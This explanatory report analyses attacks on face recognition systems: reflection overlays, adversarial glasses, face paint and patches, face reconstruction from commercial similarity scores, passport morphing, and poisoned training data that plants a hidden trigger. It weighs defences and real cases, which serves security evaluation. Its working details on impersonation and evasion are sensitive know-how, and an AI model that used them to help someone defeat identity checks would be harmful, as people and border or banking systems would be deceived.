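*Ghost Attack* is hard to place in these categories. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage trick in which an angled sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor, who appears to the audience as a transparent figure on the stage. In the attack, the glass stands between the attacker's face and the camera and reflects a picture of the victim from a tablet, so the camera records both faces on top of each other.

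If R is the share of light that the glass reflects, the camera receives

(1 − R) × attacker's face + R × victim's picture.

The paper estimates that R, the share of light the glass reflects, is about 9 percent, since its equations give about 5 percent for one surface and a pane has two. When the tablet and the attacker's face are equally bright, the victim's face supplies 9 percent of the light. When the tablet is ten times as bright, the shares are 0.91 × 1 and 0.09 × 10, so each face supplies about half. The attacker can adjust the mixture by changing the brightness, without any knowledge of the face model.

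Like a morph, the result blends two faces, but at most 0.39 percent of the images matched both people at once. As in injection, nothing false covers the attacker's face, but the camera works normally and the app receives exactly what it recorded. This makes it a presentation attack when classified by the route the false images take, and signed capture would not stop it.

The researchers filmed 100 attacks, each with a different identity, and took 8,482 frames from the videos. They tested the frames on five openly available face models. The table gives the percentage of frames that matched somebody other than the original person. For a false match rate of 5 percent, it lists matches to the face on the tablet separately from matches to a third person whose face was not in the picture.

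| Face model | Accepted as somebody else | Matched the face on the tablet | Matched a third person | Matched the face on the tablet, false match rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 0% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 0% | 7.26% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% |
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0% |

The headline figure of 32.75 percent therefore consists mostly of matches to people the attacker had not chosen. A threshold this loose would produce some of these by chance. Such matches could help an attacker who wants to pass as anyone on a list, but not one who wants to open a particular victim's bank account. The best result against a chosen victim was 9.30 percent, or 7.26 percent at the stricter setting, which is still far looser than what Apple claims for Face ID.

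The paper also counts an attack as successful if the model accepts at least one frame of the video. By that measure, 99 of the 100 attacks on ArcFace succeeded at the looser setting. But each video had about 85 frames, and at a false match rate of 5 percent, that many frames would produce at least one match 99 percent of the time without any attack, if chance matches were independent. The true chance would be lower because frames from one video are similar, but the figure is still a poor measure of the attack. The percentages in the table, however, may understate what a well-adjusted reflection could achieve, because the frames include both weak and strong reflections.

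MagFace was the most resistant model. The paper attributes this to the model's use of an embedding's length to represent image quality, which helps it recognise degraded pictures. But MagFace also rejected 14.8 percent of same-person pairs with no attack, while the other four models rejected none at the looser setting. At least part of its resistance could therefore come from rejecting poor images in general.

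The evidence about liveness checks is weaker than the evidence about matching, because no living person took part. The researchers displayed photographs of the original people on a laptop and filmed the laptop through the glass. They argue that this makes the test easier to repeat and that human subjects would not have changed the main conclusions. For a liveness test, however, a photograph on a laptop is itself a presentation attack. The three checks accepted 90 to 95 percent of these images as live without added reflections, and 96, 80 and 88 percent with strong reflections.

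The checks failed to notice the laptop even without the reflection, and for two of the three, the reflection made acceptance less likely. A check that could recognise screens might have rejected nearly everything in the experiment, with or without the reflection, but it is unknown whether it would also reject a live attacker behind the glass. The paper did not test sensors that measure depth with projected light. These might not catch such an attacker either, since they would probably detect the real face behind the reflection.

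## Adversarial examples against face matching

A mask or an injected video shows the system somebody else's face, but an adversarial example can change the result while leaving the attacker's own face in view. Unlike someone who puts on a false beard and guesses what will confuse the system, the maker of an adversarial example uses a program to measure how possible changes affect a face model's embedding and keeps the ones that help.

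In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) showed that adversarial patterns do more than cover part of the face. Users held a smartphone near the mouth, and patterns calculated for each user often stopped a commercial camera from recognising that person. The camera still recognised users when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, although the phone hid just as much of the face.

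### Dodging and impersonation

Researchers distinguish dodging, in which an attacker tries to avoid matching their own stored photograph, from impersonation, in which they try to match someone else's. Impersonation is usually harder because the attacker has to move their embedding close to the other person's, while a dodger can move it in any direction away from the stored embedding of their own face.

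Suppose the match threshold is 0.50, two photographs of the same person score about 0.70, and photographs of strangers score about 0. A dodger, who wants to avoid being recognized, has to lower the score by slightly more than 0.20, while an impostor, who wants to be matched to someone else, has to raise it by about 0.50. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.60, the dodger needs a change of only slightly more than 0.10, and the impostor needs about 0.60. A strict threshold that protects a bank from impostors would therefore make it easier to hide from a police search.

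### How a program calculates the change

For impersonation, the program has to

maximise s(f(x + δ), t) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is the attacker's picture, δ is the change, f is the face model that computes the embedding, t is the victim's embedding and s is the similarity score. The limit ε is the most any single value in the picture may change. For dodging, t is the attacker's own stored embedding and the program minimises the score instead.

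Small changes are enough because there are so many of them. A common input size is 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 2/255 is about 0.0078, which is two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each value. If its average size is 0.001, changing one value moves the score by less than 0.00001. But if every value changes in the helpful direction, the total is

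37,632 × 2/255 × 0.001 ≈ 0.30,

enough to take a dodger from 0.70 to 0.40. Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter, because its effects would mostly cancel out. If all the gradients were the same size, noise would typically move the score by only about 0.0015.

This is a linear approximation, which assumes that the gradient stays the same as the picture changes. In practice the gradient changes, so programs take many small steps and recalculate it each time. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three dodging attacks that took 50 or 100 steps, with limits of 8/255 or 12/255.

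An attacker who can see scores but not gradients can search by trial and error. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a forehead patch this way in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. Their program repeatedly tried adding random grey blobs to the patch and kept whichever one most reduced the similarity between the wearer and photographs of the wearer, using about 10,000 queries in total.

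### Printed glasses

Printing usually destroys small changes to a picture. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face recognition network by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, about 13 times as much. They therefore made large changes to a small area, the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5 percent of the picture.

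Their program looked for a pattern r that minimised

Σ L(x + r) + κ₁ × TV(r) + κ₂ × NPS(r).

L is the network's error in identifying the wearer as the target, summed over about 30 photographs of the wearer so that the pattern doesn't depend on one pose. The program also kept shifting and tilting the glasses slightly during the calculation. TV penalises contrast between neighbouring pixels, because cameras blur sharp contrasts. NPS penalises colours that the printer can't produce, and the constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of the two penalties. Later methods also average over changes in lighting, distance and camera angle.

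Three of the researchers wore the finished glasses. One network recognised ten people and the other 143, including all three wearers. Dodging succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of photographs, although one wearer needed larger frames against the ten-person network. The table shows how often each wearer passed as a randomly chosen target. The last column includes only matches where the network's confidence exceeded a threshold.

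| Network | Wearer | Target | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The wearers had big advantages, because they knew everything about the networks and stood at a fixed distance in a room with no outside windows. The networks also matched faces against a short list of known people, so without a threshold an impostor only had to make the target the top match. In a digital test on a network that could recognize 2,622 celebrities, impersonation with glasses succeeded in 91.7 percent of attempts, while dodging always worked. Sharif and colleagues suspect that impersonation is harder in a larger group because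 other people's faces lie between the attacker's and the target's.

The same team reported sturdier and less conspicuous glasses in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). Wang, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 40 papers in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) and report that the original glasses did not work against more advanced face models.

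### Painted faces

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for a single pattern that would work for anyone who painted it on their face to avoid recognition. They considered only stripes and chevrons, so the program only had to set the width, angle and colours. Painting the pattern took five to ten minutes.

They tested three patterns on 20 people, taking 1,120 photographs in all. The table shows how accurately five of the ten face models recognised photographs as showing the same person, along with the average for all ten.

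| Face model | No paint | Random pattern | Best calculated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Average of ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The random pattern, which tested the effect of merely having paint on the face, lowered the models' scores by 4.6 points on average, and the calculated pattern lowered them by another 14.7. The calculation therefore mattered, but mainly against weaker models. The pattern worked far less well against TransFace than against FaceNet, even though the program had used TransFace to calculate it.

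The same pattern seemed much more effective in simulation, where an image generator painted it onto existing photographs and average accuracy fell to 26.2 percent. The simulations still ranked the patterns correctly, so they can help to choose a design, but they are a poor guide to how well it will work on a real face.

Even the 80.2 percent average may overstate how well the paint works, because a surveillance camera takes many pictures. If recognition failed independently in 19.8 percent of them, it would fail in three pictures in a row less than 1 percent of the time. Real frames resemble each other, so the true chance would be higher. But several participants said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore a pattern. This is anecdotal, but it fits the point about thresholds, because a phone with a strict threshold is easier to dodge.

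### Attacks on models that nobody can inspect

Most attackers can't get the gradients of a commercial model, so they calculate the change on a surrogate model. The change sometimes works on the real system too, because well-trained face models represent people in similar ways. Using several surrogates at once and varying the picture during the calculation can make this more likely. But Wang and colleagues note that research on physical attacks has concentrated on classic models, and success against a classic model is weak evidence about a current product.

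An attack can fail to transfer even when the attacker has the same face model as the target system. Croft and colleagues tested one model on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities and changed only the software that finds and crops the face. One attack succeeded almost every time when the attacker and the system used the same cropping software, but only 22 percent of the time in the worst mismatch. A different crop changes which parts of the picture the model relies on, so an alteration tuned to the first crop loses much of its effect.

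A high success rate on a second model can also overstate how well an attack transfers. Kaznacheev and colleagues computed their forehead patch using ArcFace and recorded ten people wearing it. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 percent of video frames, and FaceNet, which was never queried while the patch was being computed, did so in 92 to 99 percent. In their digital tests, however, pasting a stranger's forehead onto the face defeated FaceNet 68 percent of the time and ArcFace only 6 percent. Much of the patch's success against FaceNet therefore probably comes from covering the forehead.

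Tests on commercial services are less common. Sharif and colleagues trained Face++ to recognise ten people, then attacked it with digital pictures of glasses. Two studies from the same South Korean university tested attacks on Amazon Rekognition: *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) and *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

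| Study | Attack | Tested on | Queries or attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | Impersonation with digital glasses | Face++, four pairs of people | 25 to 134 on average | Every attempt succeeded |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | Dodging with a phone screen | One camera, five people | None to calculate the pattern | 56% success |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonation with rebuilt faces | Rekognition, public face photographs | 100 for each victim | 92.8% success at a threshold of 99 |
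| Paik and colleagues | Impersonation of unknown users | Rekognition and open models | 5 to 30 login attempts | 1.75 to 9.5 times the chance rate |

The phone test is the only one of the four with real people in front of a commercial camera. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, so the 56 percent success rate comes from 125 trials but only five faces. Three older attacks succeeded 24 to 28 percent of the time. Smoothing the pattern seems to have helped, since the version without it succeeded only 48 percent of the time. Leonenkova and colleagues had expected smoothing to be unnecessary on a screen, which can show details that printers lose.

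Some papers report average confidence scores from commercial services instead of success rates. In *Adv-CPG* (2025), altered portraits scored about 77.5 out of 100 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun for similarity to the person they imitated. *Flux-Guard* (2026) also reports averages. These are hard to interpret because they don't show how many portraits would pass a given threshold. With an average of 77.5 and a threshold of 80, half the portraits would pass if half scored 95 and half scored 60, but none would pass if they all scored 77.5.

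### Rebuilding a face from scores

Kim and colleagues don't alter the attacker's picture at all. They use the service's answers to estimate the victim's embedding, and then generate a new face that has it. The attacker starts with 100 face pictures whose embeddings, x₁ to x₁₀₀, are at right angles to each other on a surrogate model. The service compares each picture with the victim's stored photograph, and the 100 scores, converted to similarities s₁ to s₁₀₀, give

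estimated embedding = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀.

If embeddings had only three numbers, scores of 0.6, 0 and 0.8 would place the victim at (0.6, 0, 0.8). Real embeddings have more than 100 numbers, so the estimate is incomplete. The researchers reduced the gap by choosing the 100 directions in which faces differ most. They also corrected for differences between the surrogate and the service. For this correction, the attacker has to collect the service's scores for their own pictures against each other, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 pictures but is needed only once.

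The new attack succeeded 92.8 percent of the time even at a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement; the default is 80. An earlier version of the attack succeeded only 0.33 percent of the time at 99. On three open models with a false match rate of one in a million, the new attack succeeded 33 to 89 percent of the time.

But the attacker has to see scores comparing their picture with the victim's stored photograph, and a login screen normally returns only a yes or a no. Paik and colleagues assume that only an insider, such as a developer of the service, can see such scores. Their own attack doesn't need the victim's scores. The attacker buys access to the same face service as the target company and uses it to compare their own pictures, which shows how the service arranges faces. A program then looks for a small set of faces that together match as many people as possible,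 and the attacker tries these on accounts whose owners they know nothing about. The queries cost at most $100.

The chance of getting into any one account remains low. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, 30 random faces would succeed about 0.03 percent of the time. Even at 9.5 times that rate, the attack would fail on more than 99.7 percent of accounts. The attack would be more useful to someone who could try 10,000 accounts and didn't care which ones they got into, since up to about 28 might open.

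### What a liveness check or a guard would change

A liveness check is unlikely to catch a living person wearing patterned glasses or paint, because the person can blink and turn their head, and their face has depth. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes 3D-printed pieces stuck to volunteers' faces. In tests with 50 pairs of attackers and victims, these pieces could fool two recognition services, a phone, and an access-control system. They also helped attackers pass commercial liveness checks. The products tested are now more than three years old.

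A check that recognises screens might, however, notice a phone held in front of the mouth. The rebuilt faces in Kim and colleagues' attack are digital pictures, so an impostor would have to print them, display them or inject them into the video. Their result shows that the matching can fail, but a complete attack would also have to get past the liveness check.

A human guard would probably notice a painted face, a patterned forehead or a phone over the mouth, though perhaps not an unusual pair of glasses. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face is usually simpler and hides a person better. Guards could also reject many of the rebuilt faces, which don't look like the people they match. In a database search, however, successful dodging removes the right photograph from the list of candidates, so the person reviewing the list never sees it.

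### Defences and the attacks that adapt to them

Raising the match threshold is the easiest defence against impostors, but it also rejects more genuine customers. On the ten-person network in Sharif and colleagues' study, a threshold that eliminated chance false acceptances also rejected 7.7 percent of genuine attempts. On the 143-person network, such a threshold accepted only 41.4 percent of genuine attempts, which made the system unusable. The rebuilt faces show that an attack can improve enough to overcome a strict threshold, which then turns away genuine customers with little benefit to security.

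Adversarial training, which recommendation systems can also use, teaches a face model to recognise people despite calculated changes to their pictures:

minimise over θ the maximum, over all permitted δ, of L(θ; x + δ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its error. This protects against the kinds of change that the model met in training, but Kilany and Mahfouz warn that other kinds can still succeed. The defence can also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, because a model that learns to ignore fine detail may lose some of what distinguishes two similar faces. NIST's finding that robustness and accuracy trade off applies here too, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the threshold.

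Input purification cleans a picture before the model processes it, for example by smoothing away fine patterns. This can also blur genuine faces, so some systems clean only the pictures that a detector has flagged. Suppose that cleaning causes the system to reject 5 percent of the genuine pictures it cleans. If the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine pictures and the system cleans only those, cleaning causes it to reject 0.1 percent of all genuine pictures. However, the protection then depends on the detector catching the altered pictures.

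Attackers can adapt by including the cleaning step in their calculation. LowKey, one of the attacks that Croft and colleagues tested, chooses changes that work on both the original picture and a blurred copy. The same approach overcomes much of the protection that differences in cropping software accidentally provide. When Croft and colleagues calculated the LowKey change over five different crops and four resizings at a time, its success against one cropping program rose from 66 to 90 percent. They drew the crops from a set of programs that included this one, so the gain might be smaller against a program the attacker had never used.

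A service can detect an attack from the pattern of queries as well as from the pictures themselves. In attacks that need thousands of queries, the attacker adjusts each query based on the last result, which leaves a pattern that the service can recognise and block. The 100 pictures used to rebuild a face don't leave this pattern, because the attacker chooses them all in advance. A service could look for those pictures, but an attacker could probably prepare another set.

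A service can also hide its scores and return only a decision. This would stop outsiders from rebuilding faces as Kim and colleagues did, though staff with access to the raw scores could still do so. Customers could no longer set their own thresholds, which many need to do for legitimate reasons.

The most effective defence in that study was to train a face model that arranges faces differently from the open models that attackers use as surrogates. The attack succeeded against it 0.13 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 89 percent against two ordinary models with the same type of network. Another model, trained to spread faces more evenly, reduced success to 41 percent. An operator would need to know how many genuine users each of these models rejects. The attacker kept the same surrogate in these tests. Paik and colleagues used only purchased scores to work out how a service arranges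 faces, so an attacker who did the same might overcome the stronger defence.

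## Morphed photographs in identity documents

A morph, or blended photograph, can let two people use the same passport. Suppose a man wanted by the police is trying to leave the country. He finds an accomplice who looks somewhat like him and has no criminal record, and uses software to blend their photographs. The accomplice applies for a passport in his own name and submits the blend. The clerk sees a picture that resembles the applicant and issues the passport, which the accomplice gives to the wanted man.

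Morphing is an attack on enrolment, the step at which a system records a face for later comparison. The passport is genuine, so a border guard who inspects its paper and chip finds nothing wrong. At an automated gate, the liveness check correctly accepts a living person and the matching software correctly finds that the traveller resembles the photograph, so the wrong person can get through.

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) trace the idea in the academic literature to *The Magic Passport*, a 2014 paper by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni. The attack remains possible because, as Busch notes, most countries still let applicants supply their own photographs, usually on paper.

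### Why one picture can match two people

Let a and b be the embeddings of the two faces, each of length one, and let c be their similarity, a · b. The point halfway between them is (a + b)/2. Its dot product with a is (1 + c)/2, and its length is √((1 + c)/2). Dividing the dot product by the length gives the midpoint's cosine similarity to a:

((1 + c)/2) / √((1 + c)/2) = √((1 + c)/2).

The similarity to b is the same. For two strangers with c = 0, it is √0.5, or about 0.71. Both people would score well above a match threshold of 0.4, although they score 0 against each other. For two people who look somewhat alike, with c = 0.2, the similarity rises to 0.77.

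A border gate takes a new picture of the traveller, which lowers these scores. If the new picture has a similarity of s to the traveller's picture used in the morph, and the differences between the two are unrelated to the accomplice's face, its similarity to the midpoint is s × √((1 + c)/2). With s = 0.70, this gives 0.49 for strangers and 0.54 for the two people who look alike, so a careful choice of accomplice matters more at a strict gate.

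A real morph only approximates the midpoint between two faces' embeddings, because the software blends the pictures, and the embedding of a blended picture isn't generally the average of the two original embeddings. For example, the overlaid faces in *Ghost Attack* almost never matched both people.

A morph doesn't have to blend the two faces equally. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* quotes Uwe Seidel of Germany's federal criminal police as saying that 30 percent of another person's facial features can be enough for a match. In the simplified model with c = 0.2, a point with 70 percent of one embedding and 30 percent of the other has similarities of 0.93 and 0.54 to the two faces. An accomplice could therefore apply in person with a picture that looks mostly like their own face.

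### Blended and generated morphs

Landmark-based software marks matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes, and divides each face into triangles between these points. It then moves the triangles to average positions and averages their colours. This leaves traces where the faces don't line up exactly, especially around the eyes. Some programs hide traces outside the face by placing the blended face on the accomplice's original background.

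Image-generating networks can produce morphs. One method, MIPGAN, represents each of two faces as a list of numbers, averages the lists and generates a new picture from the result. It adjusts the picture to look natural and to keep both identities. According to Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, cited in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, the hardest morphs to detect now come from diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise.

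### What detectors can find

A single-photo detector looks for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or a loss of sharpness. It can also examine camera noise. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* explains that every camera leaves its own faint pattern of errors in a picture. A mixture of two patterns therefore suggests a morph. But retouching can remove visible traces, and printing and scanning a picture makes detection much harder.

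A two-photo detector compares the suspect picture with a trusted one, such as the picture from a border gate. One common type computes an embedding of each picture and passes both to a classifier trained on genuine pairs and morphs. Another, called demorphing, tries to reconstruct the other person in the morph. If the suspect picture m is the midpoint (a + b)/2 of the traveller's face a and the accomplice's face b, then 2m − a = b. With a genuine passport, m is close to a, and the calculation returns roughly the traveller's own face.

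NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018, partly on morphs that developers have never seen. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-photo detectors generally missed more than 88 percent of morphs when they flagged 1 percent of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5 percent of morphs made with the university's own method.

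The table gives later results. The 2022 figures come from *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022), the 2025 figures from NIST, and the 2026 figure from Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

| Year | Morphs caught with one photograph | Morphs caught with a trusted second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 60 to 90% for some morphing methods, under 5% for high-quality manual morphs | 64 to 91% |
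| 2025 | Up to 100% for familiar morphing software, well below 40% for unfamiliar software | 72 to 90% |
| 2026 | No new figure | About 72% for one leading detector |

The false alarm rate was 1 percent in 2022 and 2026. NIST gives the same rate for the best single-photo result in 2025 but doesn't state one for the two-photo range.

An attacker can choose the software, so the low figure for unfamiliar programs matters more to a passport office. Two-photo detectors are more consistent, but their range has changed little since 2022. They may still have improved, because NIST keeps adding new kinds of morph to the test.

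Results also depend heavily on how many false alarms an operator can accept. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the two-photo detector that Ngan and colleagues examined in 2022 missed every morph. The main table in NIST's *FATE MORPH*, updated in January 2026, compares detectors at 0.3 percent, which is stricter than the rate behind most published figures. Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform, image quality research results encouraging* reports single-photo detectors that missed 10 percent of morphs or fewer in a European benchmark, but the benchmark's target allowed false alarms for almost 8 percent of genuine photographs.

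### Are accurate matchers easier to fool?

Busch describes a morphing paradox, in which more accurate face recognition systems are more vulnerable to morphs. An accurate system rarely rejects genuine users because it tolerates changes in lighting, expression and age. A morph differs from the face of each person blended into it much as a poor photograph would, so the system tolerates that difference too.

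The midpoint formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and two pictures of the same person score 0.70. A morph of two strangers scores 0.49, so the gate rejects it. If the developer improves the software so that two pictures of the same person score 0.80, the gate rejects fewer genuine travellers, but the morph scores 0.57 and passes.

The operator could instead use the improvement to raise the threshold to 0.60, which would stop the morph and still leave a margin for genuine travellers. But operators usually choose a threshold that keeps out strangers, who score near 0, and such a threshold can be far too low to stop a morph.

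The 2022 results from Ngan and colleagues only partly fit the paradox. Every matcher in the table had a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Matcher | Morphs that matched both people | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matcher A | 39% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary matcher B | 24% | Under 1% |
| Ordinary matcher C | 11% | 2.4% |
| Matcher designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The specially designed matcher stopped most morphs but rejected about one genuine pair in nine, which would be hard to accept at a busy airport. But matcher B did better than matcher A on both measures, so a more accurate system isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

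Newer results also contradict the strongest form of the paradox. At a workshop in May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST presented graphs for matchers from five leading developers. According to Biometric Update, the matchers' error rates had fallen markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had decreased little if at all. If greater accuracy always increased vulnerability, the matchers would have become clearly worse at resisting morphs. At the same workshop, Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna presented early research suggesting that matchers are becoming more resistant, though attacks are also improving. The evidence therefore supports the more modest claim that better accuracy alone has not solved the problem.

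Ngan hopes that morphing may become less of a problem if developers can make software that distinguishes twins, since both tasks require separating faces that are much more alike than those of strangers. Developers are still far from doing this. In Busch's example, two leading algorithms matched a pair of twins with scores that fewer than one in about two million pairs of different people would reach.

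### Known cases

*Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) recounts how German activists obtained a genuine German passport in September 2018 with a morphed photograph combining the faces of one of their members and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Their aim was political, but criminals were soon selling the same method.

The best-documented criminal cases come from Slovenia. In September 2021, Slovenian police reported more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in the previous 12 months. According to Busch, a criminal service offered Albanian citizens Slovenian passports and a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) summarises a talk by Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry, who said customers paid €15,000 to €30,000 and hoped to get refugee status in Canada.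 Several passengers on one flight had passed through automated gates before a Polish border guard caught one of them.

According to Torkar's written answers, published by NIST (2022), the crime group began with its customers and then looked for a Slovenian citizen who resembled each one. Police confirmed that all the photographs were morphs and identified both the users and the owners of the passports. They also obtained two of the passports and found that the fingerprints on the chips matched the real owner's, which helped them prosecute a Slovenian citizen. A gate that compared fingerprints could also have caught the customers, whose faces were part of the morph but whose fingerprints were not on the chip.

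### How common are morphs?

Nobody knows how many identity documents contain morphed photographs. Busch reports that European authorities knew of at least 1,000 cases detected over five years, and believes the number of unreported cases is probably many times higher. A successful morph rarely produces a complaint, because the passport's owner is an accomplice and the traveller gets through. Ngan and Grother write that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work, so the count partly depends on how alert the guards were.

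Surveys give conflicting impressions of how common morphs are. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies from 19 countries by iMARS, an EU-funded research project on manipulated identity photographs. About half of the agencies had never found a morph, and the others had found one to five. But Biometric Update also reports that in a later survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 incidents in 2024. That would be over 2,000 incidents in one year, twice the European total for five years, though some respondents may have counted the same cases, or attacks on systems other than passports.

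### Detection when people apply

A passport office can run a single-photo detector on every application. Ngan and Grother advise offices that expect few morphs to set a high detection threshold, so that their staff can review all the false alarms. For example, an office that receives 5,000 applications a day and can investigate 25 of them needs a false alarm rate of no more than 0.5 percent. A higher threshold also makes the detector miss more morphs. For remote applications, where the risk is higher, they describe setting a lower threshold and sending flagged applicants to an office to be photographed.

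Renewals are easier to check because the office has earlier photographs of the applicant. It can use two-photo detection if the earlier pictures aren't morphs. It can also search its whole database. A genuine photograph should bring up the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph may bring up two different people with scores that are high but lower. Ngan and colleagues found searching the database promising for renewals but ineffective for first applications.

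After an alarm, the guidance recommends that staff look for visible traces of morphing, check the image file's metadata and compare the picture with any earlier ones. The metadata sometimes contains the name of the morphing software, though a careful attacker would delete it. If the suspicion remains, the office should reject the application, keep the picture as evidence and ask for a trusted photograph.

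### Detection at the border

A border gate takes its own picture of the traveller, so it can use the more consistent two-photo detectors. But the passport photograph may be old, because many passports are valid for ten years, and ageing changes a face in ways that can resemble morphing. The detector's false alarms add to the matcher's, so the gate turns away more genuine travellers.

Ngan and Grother suggest that an operator could compensate for false alarms from morph detection by making the matcher slightly less strict, which would let in more impostors. This seems a poor trade-off, because the matcher would also accept more morphs, and a leading detector still misses more than a quarter of them. They also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs under supervision, which would reduce false alarms without weakening the matching.

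If the detector flags a traveller, an officer can take a new, high-quality picture and compare it with the passport photo and the gate picture. Suppose pictures of the same person normally have a similarity score of about 0.70. A score of 0.49 between the new picture and the photo in a recently issued passport would then be suspicious, especially if the new picture matches the gate picture well. With an old passport, the low score might only reflect ageing. Fingerprints are better evidence where the passport contains them, because staff often collect them in person.

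Officers' judgement is a weak safeguard. EINSTEIN's *The Morphing Attack* (2026) reports that, when people could compare two photographs, border guards averaged 64.7 percent accuracy and specialists in face comparison averaged 72.6 percent. Researchers disagree about how much training helps. *The iMARS Project* (Ong-de Jong, 2025) reports that it significantly reduces errors. But Biometric Update describes a study, presented by David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde at the May 2026 workshop, in which untrained people accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as the fraudster's photograph. Telling them about morphs improved this by only 10 percent.

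Ngan suggested at the workshop that border agencies could first run detectors in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards. This would not delay anyone and could provide better evidence of how common morphs are, but it would let some impostors travel in the meantime.

### Photographs taken under supervision

Live enrolment prevents an attacker from submitting a morph, because the authority takes the photograph itself or receives it directly from a trusted source. It works equally well against all morphing software. Busch names Norway, Sweden and Hungary as European countries where an official supervises the photograph. The iMARS project has urged other countries to phase out printed pictures.

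Germany has offered live enrolment since 2012 and began requiring it in 2025. Applicants can use a kiosk at a municipal office or go to a certified photographer. Biometric Update reports that the state-owned printing company has installed its kiosks at about 5,500 locations. In August 2025, roughly half of the pictures came from on-site equipment, and the rest came from digital cameras, scans or the cloud.

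This flexibility saves some applicants a trip, but the authority has to trust more people and equipment. Ngan and Grother recommend that offices vet photographers and have them send pictures directly over a secure connection. An unattended kiosk needs a liveness check, since an applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph.

Live enrolment also takes years to have its full effect. If a country issues ten-year passports at a steady rate, half of those in use five years later will still have photographs from before the change. Border gates must also accept passports from countries that haven't changed their rules, which is why Busch wants morph detection at every border checkpoint for now.

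## Poisoned training photographs and hidden triggers

A backdoor changes the face software itself, whereas a morph exploits software that is working normally. The backdoor adds a hidden rule that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, a model might recognise everybody correctly until somebody puts on glasses with a particular pattern, and then identify the wearer as the head of security.

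Patterned glasses can also be an adversarial example, but then the model is unaltered and the attacker must calculate a pattern that exploits its weaknesses. With a backdoor, the attacker has far more freedom to choose the pattern, because the model has learned to respond to it. A backdoored model behaves normally in tests unless a tester happens to use the trigger. Other kinds of data poisoning need no trigger. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish attacks that make a model worse in general from attacks that make it fail on particular inputs.

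### How training plants a trigger

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 photographs of its employees. An attacker who can edit this collection adds patterned glasses to 200 photographs of various people and labels them all as the head of security. These photographs have little in common except the glasses, so the model learns to associate the glasses with that person. The company tests the model on photographs without the glasses, finds that it works and installs it at the entrance. The attacker then gets in by wearing the glasses, because the model identifies him as the head of security.

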